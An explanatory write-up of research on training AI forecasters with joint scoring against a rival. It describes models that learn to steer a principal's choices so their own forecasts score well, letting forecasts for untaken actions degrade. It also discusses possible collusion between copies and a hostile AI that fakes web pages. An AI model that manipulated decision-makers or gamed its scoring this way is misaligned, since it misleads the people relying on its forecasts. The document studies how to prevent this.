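The risk depends on how surprising the requested observation is. Suppose the model assigns a 0.1% chance that a hostile AI able to fake any web page already exists, and that this AI would certainly produce the page in question. If there is only a 0.01% chance that people would produce it, the model should assign a probability of about 91% that the AI wrote it. The operators could add a condition that makes new AI systems less likely, such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, but this can't remove the chance that a hostile AI already exists. Hubinger and colleagues also consider training only on older data, when such an AI was less likely to exist, but this would leave out useful recent data and rule out predictions about the future.

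The joint rule offers no protection here. As with the museum's cameras, the danger lies in what the principal asked the forecasters to predict.

### Training against a rival

Hudson tested joint scoring in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights determines the true probability of each outcome, given the action and the situation. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences calculates the expected utility of each action from the most favourable forecast for it. It picks an action by softmax, a formula that makes actions with higher expected utility more likely but never excludes any. An action whose expected utility is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

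This principal is closer to the one in the theorem on partly random choice than to the one in Hudson's main theorem, which always takes the action that looks best. Since each of the eight actions has some chance of being chosen, the theorem on partly random choice predicts honest forecasts for all of them.

Hudson trained the forecasting models with a gradient that deliberately included their effect on the principal's choice. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether steering would arise by itself. It tests whether joint scoring prevents steering when training rewards it. Write πₐ for the probability that the principal takes action *a* and ℓₐ for the expected logarithmic loss of the forecast for that action. The model's expected loss is the sum of πₐ × ℓₐ over all eight actions. A small change in the forecasts changes this loss by the sum of

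πₐ × (change in ℓₐ) + ℓₐ × (change in πₐ)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second rewards making the principal choose actions with a low loss. In the standard two-action example, honest forecasts have an expected loss of 0.693 for action 1 and 0.562 for action 2. Making the principal ten percentage points more likely to choose action 2 would lower the model's expected loss by 0.013 without making any forecast more accurate.

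Joint scoring subtracts the rival's loss, rₐ, so the second part becomes

(ℓₐ − rₐ) × (change in πₐ)

Hudson created the rival in two ways. In the "exact" version, the rival is a copy that makes identical forecasts, and the training software treats those forecasts as constants. In the other version, dropout makes one model produce two slightly different forecasts, and the software updates the model once for each forecast, treating the other as a constant. Hudson applied dropout to all the models, so dropout alone couldn't explain the difference between those trained with a rival and those trained without one.

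The first experiment compared these two methods with ordinary training that included the reward for steering. Hudson measured accuracy twice, once giving more weight to the actions the principal was likely to take and once weighting all eight equally.

| Training | Accuracy weighted by the principal's choices | Accuracy over all actions equally | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | Highest of the three | Rises at first, then drops sharply | Levels off early |
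| Exact copy as rival | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Dropout rival | About the same as with the exact copy | About the same as with the exact copy | About the same as with the exact copy |

Both versions of joint scoring differed from training without a rival by a statistically significant amount, in accuracy and in the principal's utility.

The model without a rival learned to influence the principal's choice and then forecast the chosen action well. Its forecasts for other actions got worse as training continued. This decline reinforces itself because the less accurate the forecast for an action, the more the model gains by keeping the principal from taking it. Correcting a forecast might lower the model's score if the correction also makes the action look better.

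A developer who checked forecasts only against the results of the actions taken would have rated this model the best of the three. A company would naturally compare models the same way when choosing between them, so its choice could favour the same behaviour that this gradient produced.

The result for the exact copy follows almost directly from the formula. Identical forecasts have identical losses, so ℓₐ − rₐ is zero for every action and the reward for steering disappears. The remaining gradient is the one the model would have had if its forecasts did not influence the choice. The experiment confirms that this works in practice, but with an exact copy, joint scoring trains the model in essentially the same way as blocking the gradient.

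Even with a rival, accuracy was slightly higher for the actions the principal was likely to take. Hudson explains that in this experiment, actions with higher utility tend to have more predictable outcomes. This made the principal's preferred action more likely to be the one a steering forecaster would favor. Steering might do more harm in a world where the best action's outcome is hard to predict.

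### Training the steering out again

In the second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to correct them. One method removed the gradient through the principal's choice, which is like training only on historical data. The others were the same two versions of joint scoring.

Training against an exact copy again gave about the same results as removing the gradient. The dropout rival reduced steering faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the principal more utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the gradient but not over the exact copy. Since those two methods train the model in nearly the same way, the evidence that dropout does better is weaker than the significant result alone suggests.

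Removing the reward for steering may not stop a model that has already learned to steer. Suppose a model has learned to report a 5% chance of success for an action whose true chance is 50%. The accuracy part of the gradient is proportional to πₐ, the probability that the principal takes the action. The principal seldom takes it, so this part of the gradient barely corrects the forecast. If the model's rival is an exact copy, no other part of the gradient corrects it either.

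Now suppose dropout produces forecasts of 6% and 4%. The 6% forecast is still far too low, but its expected loss is 0.19 smaller than that of the 4% forecast. The forecaster that reported 6% would therefore gain if the principal took the action more often. Raising its forecast makes the action look better to the principal and also moves the forecast towards the truth. Hudson suggests that such small differences allow the model to get "un-stuck". The earlier preprint gave a different explanation, that the principal chose a wider range of actions during training.

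Neither explanation is certain. Under softmax, a forecast's effect on an unlikely action's probability is also roughly proportional to πₐ, so the extra push is weak for the same actions where the ordinary gradient is weak. The push would matter most if the principal responded sharply to small changes in expected utility. The dropout method updates the model twice, once for each forecast, so some of its speed may come from extra training. An experiment that gave every method the same number of updates and recorded which actions the principal took could help separate these explanations.

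Hudson also repeated the experiments with several changes and found no major difference in the results:

- The principal averaged the forecasts instead of using the most favourable one.
- The principal considered only actions with above-median expected utility.
- The quadratic rule replaced the logarithmic rule.
- More than two forecasters competed.
- The models first trained on historical data.

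The last check suggests that starting with honest forecasts doesn't protect a model if later training rewards steering.

### From the toy world to capable forecasters

Hudson's small networks don't plan or reason about their rivals. Gradient updates move them toward forecasts that score well, which a forecaster capable of search would find for itself, and the software makes each copy treat the other's forecast as fixed. The experiments therefore can't show whether a more capable system would also treat its rival's forecast as fixed, or whether two copies would collude.

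The experiments also provide little evidence about forecasters with unequal knowledge. Hudson notes that the dropout forecasts differed without leading to dishonesty. But the differences were random and came from a single model, so neither forecaster had a lasting advantage to exploit. In the earlier film example, the better system could benefit because its rival was always wrong about *Pulp Fiction*. An experimenter could test that case by giving one forecaster a permanent blind spot and checking whether the other learned to steer the principal towards it.

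In the published paper, Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, especially with real-world data. Elsewhere, Hudson is less enthusiastic. The theory is meant for systems that pursue goals more actively than the models available in 2024, so larger experiments on those models might reveal little about such systems. The experiments could still uncover practical problems or persuade more developers that the risk is real. One experiment Hudson has in mind would use population-based training to produce a forecaster that steers outcomes, then have people rate the outcomes it predicts and train a second system on those ratings. The second system might learn to make the world predictable instead of learning what people prefer.

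Hudson has also considered how to train a large model with joint scoring. Human decisions would be too expensive to collect in large numbers, so simple AI systems could act as the principal, and older language models could write the decision problems. Developers would mix these problems into the model's ordinary training. The model might learn not to steer in problems that resemble the training examples, but still steer in others. Hudson thinks it would be somewhat unnatural for a model to generalise this way, but the toy experiments don't test this.
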